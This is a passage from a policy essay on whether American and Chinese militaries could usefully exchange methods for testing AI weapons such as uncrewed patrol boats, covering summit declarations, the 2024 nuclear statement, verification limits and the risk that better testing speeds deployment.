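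Accident lessons would probably help most, because each side could learn about a rare failure without suffering it. They are also the hardest of the three to share safely. Advice to rerun the old trials in poor light is harmless, but an engineer will want to know what went wrong, and the answer may reveal a weakness. Waiting until the navy has fixed the boats helps only if no other weapon uses the same camera software. Such lessons would have to be fairly general, and at some point they would be no different from principles.

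### What governments have agreed

The formal agreements are mostly about principles too. The United States led a political declaration on military AI in 2023, and there have been international summits on responsible military use of AI. China sent a delegation to one in 2024, when its foreign ministry called for consensus on how to "standardize" military uses, according to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024). At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, neither the United States nor China joined the declaration, as Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports, though the Chinese delegate spoke in favour of "human-centered" military AI. Their decision not to join suggests that these summits are an unlikely place for the two countries to compare how they test weapons, though it doesn't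 mean that either refuses to test them.

The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is narrower and clearer than any of this. It requires a human to make the decision to use them. But a president who ordered a strike because software had mistaken a flock of birds for missiles would still be complying with it. Testing the warning software would matter as much as keeping the decision in human hands, and the statement doesn't provide for such tests.

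The 2026 understanding is much vaguer. The Straits Times quotes two versions from the same television interview with Bessent. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first would seem to rule out a boat that picks its own targets, which American rules allow after review. The second would permit the boat if an officer had ordered the patrol. According to VOA, no written statement after the talks included the understanding, so there is no text to settle which version is right.

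Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone defines which decisions must stay with humans. He also thinks there are too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. American and Chinese experts could write such scenarios together, using invented weapons so that neither army would have to reveal anything about its real equipment. They would then have to say what it means for a human to be "involved" when a commander has 20 seconds to approve a target.

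### Claims that nobody can check

The main objection to exchanges on military testing is that neither side can verify what the other says, whereas scientists in the Joint Verification Experiment could measure an explosion. If a Chinese admiral told an American one that the patrol boats had passed 30,000 trials, the American couldn't inspect the records without learning about the weapon, which the Chinese admiral wouldn't allow. A demonstration at sea would prove little, since somebody could load different software the next morning. The quick reprogramming that Directive 3000.09 requires for safety makes this problem worse.

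Supporters of exchanges reply that rivals benefit when each other's weapons don't malfunction. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) warns that countries that believe they are in a race may cut tests short, and that the resulting accidents could escalate a conflict. If a Chinese boat sank an American ship by mistake, sailors would die, and the US government might not believe it was a mistake.

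Rival militaries have a shared interest in preventing only some failures of each other's AI. In a war, a navy benefits if the enemy's uncrewed boats can't recognise its ships, but it still wants to prevent those boats from firing when nobody meant them to. Exchanges with Chinese researchers could concentrate on unintended firing, for example on how to test whether a boat stops when it loses contact with its operators.

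A shared interest in avoiding accidents is a good basis for exchanging test methods, because the recipient doesn't have to trust the sender. If Americans recommend a way of testing the stop command, Chinese engineers can try it on their own boats and see whether it finds faults. But that shared interest isn't enough to make reported results trustworthy. It gives the Chinese admiral a reason to run the 30,000 trials, but he also has a reason to claim that he ran them when he didn't. No government should agree to limit its own weapons in return for such a claim.

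The drawback that Imbrie and Kania identified remains even if everyone is honest. The number of accidents depends on the error rate and on how often the weapons have a chance to make an error. If better tests halved the error rate and the Chinese navy then sent out four times as many boats, accidents would double. In a later report for Brookings (2020), Kania feared that the PLA might rush untested weapons into use. If so, the navy would deploy the boats anyway, and better tests would make them less dangerous. But if the navy is holding them back because it doubts their reliability, help with testing could lead it to deploy them. Advice on stopping a malfunctioning boat seems safer to share than advice on recognising ships, since it adds less to the boat's ability in battle. However, a dependable stop command might also make an admiral more willing to send the boat out.
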